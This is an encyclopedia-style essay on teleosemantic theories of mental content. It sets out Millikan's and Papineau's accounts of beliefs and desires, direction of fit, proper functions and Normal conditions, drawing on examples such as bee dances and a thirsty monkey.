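# Teleosemantic accounts of descriptive and directive representation

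## Functions, representation and direction of fit

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that explain what a mental state represents by appeal to biological function, which is roughly what the state, or the system that makes or uses it, evolved or learned to do. The name comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ruth Millikan gave the approach its first full formulation in 1984. David Papineau and others published related proposals at about the same time. Most of the discussion since then has concerned beliefs, perceptions and other states that represent how things are. Desires and intentions also represent, though in a different way, and a theory of representation should explain them too.

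### A belief and a desire

A woman about to go out in the rain believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet, and she wants to keep dry. This pair of states comes from *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995). Either state can fail to match the world. If the closet is empty, her belief is false and she should give it up. If she gets soaked, her desire is unsatisfied, but nothing is wrong with it. She can go on wanting to be dry, and it makes sense for her to change into dry clothes.

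Descriptive and directive representations differ in direction of fit, an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's comparison of a shopping list with the list a detective makes of what the shopper buys. A state with a mind-to-world direction of fit is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to come to match a state with a world-to-mind direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* puts believing, suspecting and expecting in the first group, and desiring, wishing and hoping in the second. A descriptive representation represents how things are, and its truth condition is the state of affairs that would make it true. A directive representation represents what is to be done or brought about, and its satisfaction condition is the state of affairs that would satisfy it.

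This distinction depends on the words "supposed to", because a mismatch is symmetrical. If a state differs from the world, the world differs from the state by just as much. Suppose one person expects the afternoon to stay dry and another hopes that it will. If it rains, neither state matches the weather, but only the first person was mistaken. Comparing each state with the weather cannot reveal that difference. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, report that beliefs are usually said to "aim to track the world" and desires to "aim to impose themselves onto the world". This wording is metaphorical, because a belief does not literally aim at anything.

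A list's direction of fit depends on people's purposes. The shopper wrote the list in order to buy what is on it. But explaining a desire's direction of fit by a further purpose that somebody has for the desire would not help, because that purpose would need explaining too. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) finds the same regress in theories of meaning generally. If a sentence gets its meaning from the thoughts speakers connect with it, and those thoughts get theirs from further thoughts, meaning is never explained. So the "supposed to" has to come from something that is not already a mental state with content, and it has to give beliefs and desires opposite directions of fit.

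### Why causes do not settle it

The direction of causation looks like a promising starting point for explaining representation, because the world causes beliefs, while desires cause changes in the world. Perhaps a belief represents whatever causes it, and a desire represents whatever it brings about.

A well-known problem for the view that beliefs represent whatever causes them is that it leaves no room for error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On this view, her belief means something like "a cat or a small fox is present", so she has made no mistake. Any other apparent error would likewise add its cause to the belief's content and so not count as an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the resulting contents. It is one form of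 the problem of misrepresentation. A state can hardly represent that a cat is present unless it could also do so when no cat is there.

The second half fails in a corresponding way, because desires can go unsatisfied. Millikan suggests that the vast majority of our desires may never be satisfied. Some cannot be, such as the desire to square the circle. Others, such as the desire that it rain tomorrow, are for things the person normally can't bring about. If a desire represented its actual effects, the desire to square the circle would be a desire for failed geometrical constructions, and no desire would ever go unsatisfied.

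One could try to keep the causal idea but count only the good cases. Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that a representation matches its object under certain "fidelity conditions". For example, the rings in a tree stump match the tree's age if no severe drought or fire interrupted its growth. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science objects that these conditions seem to have no basis. If scientists decide which conditions are the good ones for brain activity, the theory tells us what the activity represents for them, when the question was what it represents for the animal.

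The usual cause of a representation does not determine when it is correct. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Papineau imagines a troop so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of its eagle calls. This caution would be reasonable, because a false alarm only makes the monkeys look up, whereas missing an eagle can be fatal. Most of the eagle calls would be false, but they would still be about eagles.

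### Selected functions

Biological function provides a standard of the right kind. The selected function of a trait or device is the effect that explains why things of its type were kept or copied. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping is their function because past hearts that pumped blood kept animals alive to have offspring with hearts. The noise is useful to doctors, but it did not contribute to this, so it is not what hearts are for. Millikan's term is "proper function", and she explains in *Biofunctions* that "proper" has its older sense of "one's own" and does not imply correctness or merit.

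*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a rough version of the main clause of Millikan's definition. An item has F as a function if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because they had the features it copied, and if it exists because, in a causal and historical sense, they did F. The trait must also have prevailed over actual alternatives because of this effect, a requirement that distinguishes functions from the stages of any process that happens to repeat itself.

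Many writers allow that functions can come from an individual's learning as well as from genetic selection, and Millikan extends the definition of function to words, customs and tools. Some philosophers tie functions to recent selection, because selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, yet penguins' flippers no longer have that function. Critics object to the reliance on history with the example of Swampman, an imaginary perfect double of a person that forms by accident and so has no selected functions.

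Defining functions by history allows Millikan's theory to account for failure. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function because of the history of hearts. The philosopher Robert Cummins analysed another sense of the word in the 1970s, in which the function of a part is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. For example, clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, but a cloud that produces no rain has not malfunctioned, because it was never *for* anything. Millikan regards both notions as legitimate, but only hers supplies a standard that a thing can fall short of, which is needed to explain how beliefs can be false and desires unsatisfied.

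A thing can have a function that it almost never performs. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, uses the example of sperm. Very few sperm reach an ovum, but the tail's function is still to get them there, because only the sperm that reached one passed on their genes. Another of her examples is the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

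Millikan's *Explanation in Biopsychology* lists the eyeblink reflex among the functions that animals perform with almost lawlike regularity. This is compatible with the reflex often failing, because a device usually has a chain of functions, each helping to bring about the next. Nearly every blink briefly covers the eye, but few perform the later function of keeping out grit. Similarly, a desire to keep dry may reliably send someone hunting for an umbrella but much less reliably keep her dry.

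In this literature, "supposed to" means only that a history of selection has set a standard, and it doesn't imply approval. For example, a rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something afterwards avoids whatever tastes the same, even if the illness was an infection unrelated to the food. Millikan points out that such a rat could end up refusing corn when corn is the only food that could keep it from starving. Its aversion would still be doing what the rat's learning mechanism gave it the function of doing.

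### Normal conditions

A device can fail because it is damaged, but an undamaged device can also fail because its surroundings lack something that its ancestors' surroundings had. Millikan accounts for the second kind of failure with what she calls Normal conditions, the circumstances one must cite to explain how devices of a given type performed their function in the past.

In her example, a male hoverfly hovers in one place and darts after any female that flies past. A fixed rule converts the position and speed of the image on his retina into a turn that will intercept her, rather than one toward her current position. The rule works because females are all about the same size, so that he first detects them at about 0.7 metres, and because they cruise at about 8 metres per second. An explanation of why the rule worked for ancestral males must mention these facts, so they belong to the mechanism's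 Normal conditions. Normal conditions need not be common, since males also chase pebbles and distant birds, and the conditions are then absent even though nothing is wrong with the fly.

"Normal" cannot mean "such that the device works properly", because the explanation of function would then be circular. Nor can it mean "average". Millikan asks us to suppose that somebody has tossed every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. Amos's disposition under average conditions would then be to explode, since the average mouse would be in a vacuum.

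Beliefs can also be false without any malfunction. A person's memory and eyesight may work perfectly well, but her belief about where the umbrella is will still be false if her brother borrowed it this morning.

### Producers, consumers and the proposal

Hearts have selected functions but represent nothing, so having a function is not enough for representation. Representation also requires a producer, which makes the representation, and a consumer, which uses it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. Diving benefits them if there is danger and otherwise wastes energy. Both systems can also be inside one animal. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes it. Tree rings have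 no consumer of this kind. A forester can read a tree's age from them, but nothing in the tree uses them.

On the teleosemantic proposal, a state is a representation when a producer and a consumer have functions, acquired through selection, that they perform together by using it. The state is descriptive, with C as its truth condition, if the consumer can perform its functions in the Normal way only when C obtains. It is directive, with C as its satisfaction condition, if the consumer has the function of bringing C about, guided by the state.

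This rough version is simpler than any one author's theory, and some teleosemanticists give the producer a much larger role in determining content, but it is enough to explain the asymmetry between the woman's belief and her desire. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes this asymmetry as a division of labour. With a descriptive state, the producer has the task of matching the state to the world so that the consumer can do its own work. Whatever in the woman turns her beliefs into action will send her to the closet, but she will get an umbrella only if there is one there, so the match has to be in place before she acts. With a directive state, the consumer has the task of producing the match. If she is still wet, the consumer has either not finished its task or failed at it, and in both cases the remedy is to act on the world.

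On this account, an unsatisfied desire is also a kind of failure, because a function has not been performed. Descriptive and directive representations differ in the stage of the process at which they should match the world, and therefore in whether the representation or the world needs correcting when they don't match.

### Two questions

The proposal answers two questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the representational status question and the content-determination question. The first is what makes a state a representation at all. The second, which includes direction of fit, is why the state has the particular content it has.

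A theory may explain well what a state represents but explain poorly why it counts as a representation at all, or the reverse. Nearly everyone agrees that river pebbles represent nothing and that some activity in the visual brain does represent, but there is no such agreement about vervet alarm calls or the chemical signals bacteria use to respond to their own numbers. A critic can grant that *if* a bacterial signal represents anything, teleosemantics correctly identifies what it represents, and still deny that it represents. This worry motivates William Ramsey's "job description challenge", the demand that a theory show what a state does that makes it worth calling a representation.

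The content question is also difficult, and teleosemanticists have spent more time on it. It is easy to agree that a beaver's splash has to do with danger, but harder to say whether it means that danger is nearby or means *dive*.

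## Millikan's account of descriptive and directive representations

Millikan holds that a beaver's splash means both that there is danger and that other beavers should dive. Danger and diving play different roles in the history that explains why beavers splash and why other beavers respond. The splash caused other beavers to dive, and diving helped them only if there was already danger. Millikan developed the theory behind this view in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and gave a shorter version in "Biosemantics" (1989).

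### Intentional icons and mapping rules

Millikan's basic notion is the intentional icon, a sign that stands between a producer and a consumer adapted to each other and that is supposed to correspond to the world according to a definite rule. Splashes, bee dances, sentences and beliefs are all icons. In her early work she reserved the word "representation" for more sophisticated icons, such as beliefs, but by 1995 she was applying it to bee dances too.

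The rule maps variations in the sign onto variations in the world. Splashes vary in time and place, and each one maps onto danger at that time and place. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in their *Introduction* to a collection on Millikan's work, use this to explain why a splash means danger and not oxygen. Beavers can't flee without oxygen, so oxygen is also among the Normal conditions for their escape. But the time and place of splashes vary with those of danger, not with where the oxygen is.

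A mapping rule specifies how a sign has to correspond to the world for the sign's consumer to do its job, whereas a correlation is a statistical measure over many actual pairs, such as the ring counts and ages of a forest's trees. False alarms like those of the cautious vervets therefore weaken the correlation without changing the rule. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) use this difference to reply to Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who argue that adding functions to correlations does not produce anything that can be true or false. Mann and Pain agree, but they point out that Millikan's theory does not start from correlations.

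What a sign represents depends on its consumer's job, so a sign need not represent its cause. "Biosemantics" describes bacteria that oxygen would kill. Tiny magnets inside them, called magnetosomes, pull them toward magnetic north, which in the northern hemisphere slopes downward, away from the oxygen-rich surface water. The magnetic field causes the pull, but Millikan holds that the pull represents the direction of oxygen-free water, because the bacterium survives by swimming to such water and gains nothing from the north as such. Philosophers who give the producer a larger role dispute this.

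### A bee dance worked through

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances on the vertical comb, waggling as it runs in a straight line. The angle between this run and the vertical corresponds to the angle between the nectar and the sun, and the duration of the run corresponds to the nectar's distance from the hive. Suppose, for illustration, that each second of waggling corresponds to 1,000 metres. A run of 1.5 seconds, 40 degrees to the right of vertical, then maps onto nectar 1,500 metres from the hive and 40 degrees to the right of the sun.

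The 1984 definition, which Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, quotes and examines, asks for more than a list of such pairs. Changes to the sign must correspond one to one to changes in what it maps onto. Let *m* be the mapping rule, *f* the operation of turning a dance 10 degrees further from the vertical, and *g* the operation of turning a location 10 degrees further from the sun. Then for any dance *d*,

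*m*(*f*(*d*)) = *g*(*m*(*d*)).

Turning the dance and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule and then turning the location. In the example, both give nectar 1,500 metres away at 50 degrees. This gives content even to dances that no bee has performed. Shea imagines that, by chance, no bee ever danced at 84 degrees. Such a dance would still have a truth condition, because the bees' mechanisms work in the same systematic way at every angle.

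In the past, bees that watched a dance flew in the direction and to the distance that matched it, and the colony benefited when there was nectar at that place. The presence of nectar at 1,500 metres and 40 degrees is therefore a Normal condition for the flight's success, and it is the dance's truth condition. The dance also has the function of guiding bees to that place, so their arrival there is its satisfaction condition.

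The truth condition and the satisfaction condition can therefore fail separately. If a farmer mows the clover after the dancer has left it, the watching bees will fly to the right place and find no nectar. The dance was false, although the bees did what it directed. If the clover is still in bloom but a crosswind carries the bees off course, the dance was true but not satisfied. Both conditions fail when a dance indicates a spot in the middle of a lake and the bees stay at home. Millikan mentions that a bee will ignore a dance if it already knows there is a large body of water at the indicated place.

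On Millikan's account, a representation is true if it matches the world in the way its consumer requires, however the match came about. For example, a bee with a damaged sense of gravity might dance at 60 degrees when the clover is at 40. If there happens to be other nectar at 60 degrees, the dance is true, and the watching bees do as well as if the dancer had been healthy.

### Two unlike definitions

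The definitions in the 1995 paper *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* are close to the rough teleosemantic proposal already given. A directive representation has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it to produce its satisfaction condition. Millikan compares it to a blueprint. Ryder and colleagues give the example of a state in the motor cortex whose function is to get the rest of the motor system to arrange the limbs in a certain way. This too involves a mapping rule, since different states of the cortex are supposed to produce correspondingly different arrangements, including some that never occurred in any ancestor.

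According to Millikan, a representation is descriptive because of the condition that its users need if they are to do their own jobs in the Normal way. She does not adopt the parallel definition, on which a representation is descriptive if it has the function of matching its truth condition, and writes that "what makes a representation descriptive is not its function". *Troubles with Wagner's Reading of Millikan*, her short reply to a critic, likewise locates the content of descriptive representations in the most proximate Normal conditions for proper performance, and not in functions.

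This asymmetry arises because a selected function is always an effect. The dance causes the bees' flight but not the presence of the nectar, and a belief that an umbrella is in the closet doesn't cause it to be there. So a representation can have the function of bringing about its satisfaction condition, but not its truth condition. The *producer* of a belief, however, can have the function of making true beliefs, because making beliefs is something it does.

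The word "proximate" keeps the truth condition from including too much. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga describes the proximate explanation as the least detailed Normal explanation. For the heart, this explanation includes a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses. A more detailed one would add where the impulses come from, and a complete one would have to include the fact that gravity stayed constant. For the bees, the least detailed explanation includes the nectar at the end of the flight but not the spring rain that made the clover grow.

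Millikan applies the distinction to language too. Speakers keep using imperative sentences because hearers comply with them often enough, and declarative sentences because hearers often enough gain true beliefs from them. Nobody could learn a language in which too many of the sentences they heard were false. Millikan also says that declaratives have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers. This is consistent with her definition because the sentence produces the hearer's belief but usually not whatever makes the sentence true, which remains a condition under which the sentence performs its function.

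### One belief, many desires

Unlike a bee dance, which has one use, the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet has many. A woman who believes this will go to the closet if she wants to keep dry. If a neighbour asks to borrow an umbrella, she will send him there. If she is wondering whether Susan has returned a borrowed umbrella, she may conclude that Susan has, without moving at all. In her reply to her critic, Millikan insists that beliefs never have the function of producing any specific behaviour.

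The consumer of the belief is the apparatus with which the woman makes inferences and decisions. It has the functions of helping to fulfil her desires and of reaching true conclusions. She uses the belief differently in each case, but every explanation of how it helped includes the fact that there is an umbrella in the closet, which is the belief's truth condition. The variety of uses makes this easier to see, because it rules out conditions that matter for only one use. For example, the neighbour has to be able to find the closet, but this is irrelevant to the inference about Susan.

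She may also succeed by luck. Suppose the closet contains no umbrella, but she finds a raincoat there and puts it on. Her false belief has helped her stay dry. If the truth condition were whatever allowed the belief to be useful, the presence of the raincoat would satisfy it. The definition excludes this by requiring success in the Normal way, which here means the way that explains why systems that use beliefs have generally helped people get what they want.

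No ancestor of the woman had a belief about this closet, so the content of her belief must come from a rule that covers new cases, as with the bee that danced at 84 degrees. But Shea points out that the angle and the duration of a dance each have their own truth condition. A run of 1.5 seconds means that nectar is 1,500 metres away, whatever the angle. The concept of an umbrella, by contrast, is neither true nor false until it combines with other concepts in a thought. Shea finds it less clear how functions like those of the bee dance apply to such components. The account of the umbrella belief therefore depends on a further theory of concepts, and the bee dance offers little guidance on what that theory should be.

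### Content as an aspect of attitude

Millikan holds that "content is an aspect of attitude". She rejects the order of explanation in a common view of belief and desire. On that view, someone who believes that the window is shut and someone who wants it to be shut have states with the same content, *that the window is shut*, and the attitude of believing or desiring gives that content a direction of fit.

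The claim follows from Millikan's definitions. A dance's truth condition is what must be the case for the watching bees to succeed, and its satisfaction condition is what the dance is supposed to get them to do. These conditions differ, and nothing else about the dance supplies a neutral content from which both could have come. The definitions also imply that one representation can have two contents at once, each relative to a different attitude.

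Millikan can still allow that the belief and the desire about the window concern the same state of affairs. She calls content an abstraction from something fuller that already includes an attitude. One can abstract the window's being shut from both the belief and the desire, just as one can abstract a shape from a coin and a plate. But neither the content nor the shape existed before the things it was abstracted from.

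Practical reasoning poses some difficulty for this claim about attitude. The woman wants to keep dry and believes that an umbrella will keep her dry, and she takes the umbrella because what she wants is also what she believes it will bring about. This is easy to explain if beliefs and desires share neutral contents. Millikan has to explain it through the history of the systems that use beliefs and desires together. That history must have made an inner symbol for being dry map onto the same condition in both. Such an explanation seems possible, but *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* doesn't attempt one. The paper presents the claim about attitude as a consequence of its definitions, so support for the claim depends on how well those definitions hold up.

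### Desires that are never satisfied

As with the sperm's tail, desires can have the function of getting themselves satisfied even if most never are. But this doesn't explain how a desire that has never led to anything comes to have that function.

Millikan begins with the systems that make and use desires. Their function is to form desires whose fulfilment would benefit the person and then, in favourable circumstances, to act on those desires and fulfil them. The systems survived because they completed this process often enough. Even a desire that never goes beyond a wistful thought is a stage in this process, which is supposed to end in the desire's fulfilment.

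A directive representation can be satisfied without performing this function. If a farmer wants it to rain tomorrow and it does rain, the desire is satisfied, but it did not guide anybody to make it rain, and it could not have. One can compare this with a bee that waggles for 40 seconds. The invented rule maps this dance onto a place 40 kilometres away, farther than honeybees forage. It would be natural to say that the dance directs bees to go there, even though they can't.

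The desire to square the circle is more difficult. This is the desire to construct, with only a ruler and compass, a square with the same area as a given circle, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882. There is at least a place 40 kilometres from the hive, but there is no possible state of affairs in which someone has squared the circle, so a rule that maps desires onto states of affairs has nothing to map this desire onto. Millikan replies only that such cases have no bearing on the claim that desires are satisfied when things go properly. A fuller reply would probably be that the desire could get its content from the concepts of a square, an area and a compass, which people have used in many true beliefs and satisfied desires. But this reply requires the same theory of concepts as the umbrella belief.

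### Is the definition circular?

Millikan defines a directive representation by its satisfaction condition, but that condition is its content, which a theory of representation is supposed to explain. In the 1995 paper, she writes that she is assuming the notion of content and explaining only how descriptive and directive representations differ. Any answer to this difficulty therefore has to come from her earlier work, where the mapping rule looks like the obvious candidate. If the rule pairs each sign with a state of affairs, the definition can refer to that state of affairs without calling it a satisfaction condition.

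The trouble with mapping rules is that any two sets of the same size can be paired one to one, usually in a great many ways, and in mathematics each pairing is as good a mapping as any other. Shea illustrates this with another invented code, in which the number of waggles corresponds to the distance to the nectar.

| Waggles | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
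| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Rule A divides 300 metres by the number of waggles, while Rule B follows no simple formula. If the watching bees have always flown the distances specified by Rule A, and the colony did well when there was nectar at those distances, then Rule A gives the content. But if the bees had been disposed to fly the distances specified by Rule B, and the dancers had matched their waggles to nectar at those distances often enough, Rule B would have given the content instead. Both rules exist as mathematical objects in either case, so a rule's existence does not determine whether it gives the content.

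Shea concludes that function alone fixes content. Millikan has sometimes written as if mapping were the basic relation between a representation and the world, and function were needed only to explain error. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that there are far too many mappings for mapping to be the basic relation. On Shea's reading, this objection fails because the theory never relied on the mere existence of a mapping. The history of the producer and consumer determines which mapping matters.

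This also removes the circle. We start with what consumers did in response to each variant of the sign and keep the effects that help explain why the producer and consumer survived. The rule by which those effects varied with the sign then assigns an effect to each sign, and "satisfaction condition" is just a name for that effect. Artiga shows how to replace words such as "interpreter" and "helping", which might seem to bring mental notions back in. An interpreter is a system that takes a state as input and has the selected function of producing some activity as output. A producer helps a consumer if the two evolved together such that the producer's success Normally depends on the consumer doing its own job.

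This repair leaves another problem, because a sign has many selected effects. The watching bees set off at 40 degrees to the sun, arrive at the clover, collect nectar and feed the colony, which then reproduces, and all of this helps to explain why bees dance. The mapping rule narrows these effects down, perhaps more than Shea's conclusion suggests, because it excludes those that don't vary with the dance. A well-fed colony, for example, is the same result whether the nectar was at 40 degrees or at 84. But setting off, arriving and collecting all vary with the angle, so the rule does not choose among them. In 1984 Millikan chose the bees' being where the nectar is, which is sensible, but the definition does not single it out. Similarly, a desire to keep dry leads to opening the closet, putting up the umbrella, staying dry and perhaps avoiding a chill, and the account still has to explain why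 only staying dry would satisfy the desire.

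## Papineau's account of belief and desire

Millikan's theory covers signs of every kind, including splashes and bee dances, whereas David Papineau developed his version of teleosemantics for beliefs and desires. He first proposed it in *Representation and explanation* (1984) as a solution to a problem for functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role between perception and behaviour. Suppose a woman wants ice cream, believes there is some in the fridge, and walks to the fridge. A functionalist can explain the walk by how these two states interact inside her head. The problem is that this explanation would work just as well if neither state represented anything.

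Papineau's answer is that contents explain success as well as movement. The woman would have walked to an empty fridge in just the same way. She got ice cream because her belief was true. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of the book *Philosophical Naturalism*, therefore defines both kinds of content by their part in getting people what they want:

- A desire's satisfaction condition is the result that the desire has the selected function of producing.
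- A belief's truth condition is whatever must be the case for actions that rest on the belief to be sure of satisfying the desires behind them.

### A thirsty monkey

In one of Papineau's examples, a monkey's thirst and its belief that there is water in the stream together make it walk there to drink. Monkeys have thirst because it led their ancestors to take in water, which kept them alive. The satisfaction condition of the thirst is therefore that the monkey takes in water. Walking to the stream reliably gets the monkey water only if there is water in the stream, so this is the belief's truth condition.

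Like the belief about the umbrella, this belief can serve other desires, such as a desire to cool off, and its truth condition is the condition that must hold for each of these uses to succeed.

As on Millikan's theory, what caused a belief makes no difference to its content. In *Is Representation Rife?* (2003), Papineau describes a forgetful person who goes to the fridge for ice cream because of what used to be in it. Her belief is nonetheless that there is ice cream in the fridge now, because that is what must be true for her action to succeed.

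The definition of truth seems circular, because an action usually rests on several beliefs. A true belief about the water guarantees the monkey a drink only if its other beliefs, such as its belief about where the stream is, are also true. Papineau replies that we should work out the truth conditions of all an agent's beliefs together, like a set of simultaneous equations. In each equation, one belief's truth condition ensures success if the conditions of the other beliefs also hold, and the right contents are the ones that satisfy every equation.

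Bad reasoning can also make an action fail even when it starts from true beliefs, so the definition has to assume that the agent reasons validly. But philosophers usually define a valid inference as one that preserves truth, and the definition is meant to explain truth. Papineau solves this by giving the reasoning mechanism its own selected function, which is to produce new beliefs whose conditions are sure to hold if the conditions of the old ones do. He can then explain truth and validity together, without assuming either.

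### Why desire comes first

Selected functions are always effects, but for Papineau, as for Millikan, a belief is not supposed to produce any specific behaviour. A monkey's thirst has the function of getting water into the monkey, whatever the monkey believes. So an account based on functions has to begin with desires. Selection favours the ability to form a belief only indirectly, because the belief helps to satisfy whichever desires are active.

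There is also a logical reason for this order. Beliefs and desires are connected by the principle that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires that prompted them. Papineau compares using this principle alone to solving one equation with two unknowns. Suppose we interpreted the monkey's thirst as a desire for shade, and its belief as the belief that there is shade by the stream. If that belief were true, walking to the stream would satisfy that desire, so the principle would hold, just as it would if we interpreted the desire and belief as being about water. Something else has to determine that the monkey wants water, and for Papineau this is the history of thirst.

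Philosophers call the definition of truth, taken on its own, *success semantics*. It goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1927, and Jamie Whyte used the name as the title of a 1990 paper. Papineau accepts success semantics as an account of belief but argues that it is incomplete without an explanation of what desires are for.

Desire is prior to belief only in the order of explanation. Desires depend on beliefs to perform their functions, just as beliefs depend on desires. For example, a monkey's thirst can't lead it to drink water if all its beliefs about water are false.

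### Which effect is the object of a desire?

A woman's desire for something sweet leads her to take some chocolate from her desk drawer and eat it. Her blood sugar rises, she has more energy, and in the long run she is slightly more likely to have children. Selection favoured such desires because they had effects all along this chain, so the history of selection does not by itself settle which effect the desire is for. Millikan's definition left the same problem open for the desire to keep dry. Papineau calls such a series of effects a "concertina" and deals with its early and late stages separately.

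Papineau points out in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, a Spanish translation of a 1998 paper, that the early stages of the chain vary with what the agent believes. If the woman thought that the drawer was empty and that the café over the road had cake, the same desire would take her across the road. Opening the drawer is therefore an effect of the desire together with a particular belief. The function of the desire itself must be a result that it is supposed to produce whatever she believes, and the first such result in the chain is eating something sweet.

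Energy and children also come at the end of every route, so excluding them requires another test. Papineau borrows one from Karen Neander, who asks which failures would show that a given part is malfunctioning. The lungs have the function of getting oxygen to the muscles, but if the muscles receive none, the heart may be what is malfunctioning. If the blood receives no oxygen, the lungs are malfunctioning, so oxygenating the blood is the function peculiar to the lungs. Papineau applies this test to sexual desire. A failure to conceive may be due to infertility, but he holds that a lack of sexual activity does imply that the desire is malfunctioning. Similarly, if the woman eats the chocolate and gets no energy from it, her digestion may be at fault.

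This test works less well for desires than for lungs. If the woman eats nothing sweet, her desire may still be working properly, because someone may have emptied the drawer. Papineau could reply that an unhelpful environment can make even a healthy trait malfunction, as he has argued against Neander elsewhere. But that would make it hard to explain why the woman wants sweetness and not sugar. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, points out that sugar provided the biological benefit, and the sweet taste merely came with it because everything sweet our ancestors ate contained sugar. Even so, a sugar-free sweet satisfies the desire. Kingsbury says that when someone eats one, the environment has gone wrong and the desire has not. If so, an empty drawer is not a malfunction of the desire either, and the test no longer picks out eating something sweet. If an unhelpful environment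 does make the desire malfunction, then the desire also malfunctions when someone eats a sugar-free sweet, and sugar is again as good a candidate as sweetness.

The 1993 chapter contains a different test, which seems to work better. A desire's specific purpose is the result it makes us pursue whether or not we think this result will lead to anything further. People go on wanting chocolate after they accept that more of it won't help them pass on their genes. Likewise, someone who knows a sweet contains no sugar may want it just as much. Papineau contrasts us with imaginary "super-brains", who would want ice cream only as long as they thought it improved their chances of reproducing.

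This test concerns how a desire operates now, so Papineau also has to show that selection made it operate this way. He argues that our ancestors could not have worked out which actions would leave them with the most descendants. They could work out how to get food, warmth and sex, which usually went with having descendants, so selection gave them desires for these things instead. This explains why the objects of desires are steps towards reproduction rather than reproduction itself, but it is less clear that it settles exactly which steps they are.

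Papineau concedes in a footnote to the 2003 paper that the content of beliefs and desires also depends on which system we consider. If we treated them as parts of a larger system for producing children, beliefs about possible sexual partners would be beliefs about possible co-parents. He concludes that anyone who wants definite contents must count only the role of states within the belief-desire system. Selection alone doesn't seem to require this restriction, because it shaped the larger system too.

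### Whyte's alternative

Whyte proposed in 1991 that we can identify the object of a desire by what makes the desire go away, and Bertrand Russell had suggested something similar in 1921. Hunger goes away when we eat, so hunger is a desire for food. This proposal would complete success semantics without appealing to evolution. Papineau objects that satisfying a desire sometimes strengthens it, as when we eat salted peanuts. Desires can also disappear because we fail to satisfy them, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour.

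Another possibility, which Papineau associates with Fred Dretske, is that a desire's object is the result that rewards, and so strengthens, the behaviour the desire causes. If the woman finds chocolate in her drawer, she becomes more likely to open the drawer the next time she wants something sweet. This account deals with both previous counterexamples. Peanuts reward us for reaching into the bowl even though they make us want more, and the fox's failure to get the grapes does not reward his jumping.

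Papineau replies that he has often satisfied a desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop without coming to want to visit the shop for its own sake. This reply is weak as it stands because, by his own description, reinforcement only makes an action more likely when the same desire returns, and a habit of going to the shop for chocolate would fit that description. His better point is that people can choose their actions by deliberating. Someone who gets chocolate through a plan devised for one occasion need not become more likely to repeat it.

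*Naturalistic Representation*, Devitt's (1991) review of Papineau's 1987 book *Reality and Representation*, raises a difficulty for both kinds of proposal. A fan wants the Redskins to win, and they do, but the fan never hears about it. The desire is satisfied, but the win neither ends it nor rewards anything the fan did. Devitt directs this objection at Papineau, who allows that some desires get their functions from individual learning and not from genes. If such desires are selected because satisfying them is rewarding, Papineau has the same problem as Whyte.

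Defenders of success semantics can also ask why the past should matter. If a monkey's beliefs and desires now work together to get it water, it seems to represent water whatever its ancestors did. Papineau uses history partly because it can settle cases that ordinary psychology leaves open. He imagines a woman who keeps wanting to go to a certain spot in a park but can't tell whether she goes for the flowers, the quiet or something else. On his theory, she wants whichever past effect of the desire caused it to persist.

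His other main argument is an analogy with watches. We could define a watch as any portable thing that shows the time, whether or not anybody designed it. But every actual watch had a designer, and to understand how one works we need to think about what the designer meant its parts to do. Papineau thinks the same is true of minds, with selection in place of the designer. He admits that this point is about method, not principle, since an investigator could in theory work out the whole mechanism by observation. The analogy shows that history is useful for finding out what states represent, but it gives success semanticists little reason to accept that history gives the states their contents. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, Papineau argues that teleosemantics is a scientific reduction, like the theory that water is H₂O, and so merely imaginary creatures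 can't refute it.

### Lucky and helpless agents

Kingsbury describes someone who wrongly thinks it is going to rain and takes an umbrella, which protects her from the spray of a burst water pipe. As with the raincoat in the closet, a false belief helps satisfy a desire.

Papineau's definition allows for such luck because it applies to types of belief and not to single occasions. The burst pipe made one action succeed, but burst pipes would not generally ensure the success of actions based on the belief that it will rain. Papineau makes a similar point by supposing that the stream has dried up and that the monkey finds a pool on its way there. Its thirst has performed its function, but its belief has not, because the belief's function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water *in the stream*. He compares this to a case in which an insect's camouflage delights a child, whose laughter scares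 off a bird, so that the camouflage saves the insect without hiding it.

Kingsbury's other case is a person tied to a railway track with a train approaching. She could have every relevant true belief and still be unable to satisfy her desire to survive. Devitt likewise objects that "truth does not guarantee success", because much of what people want depends on nature, the economy or other people.

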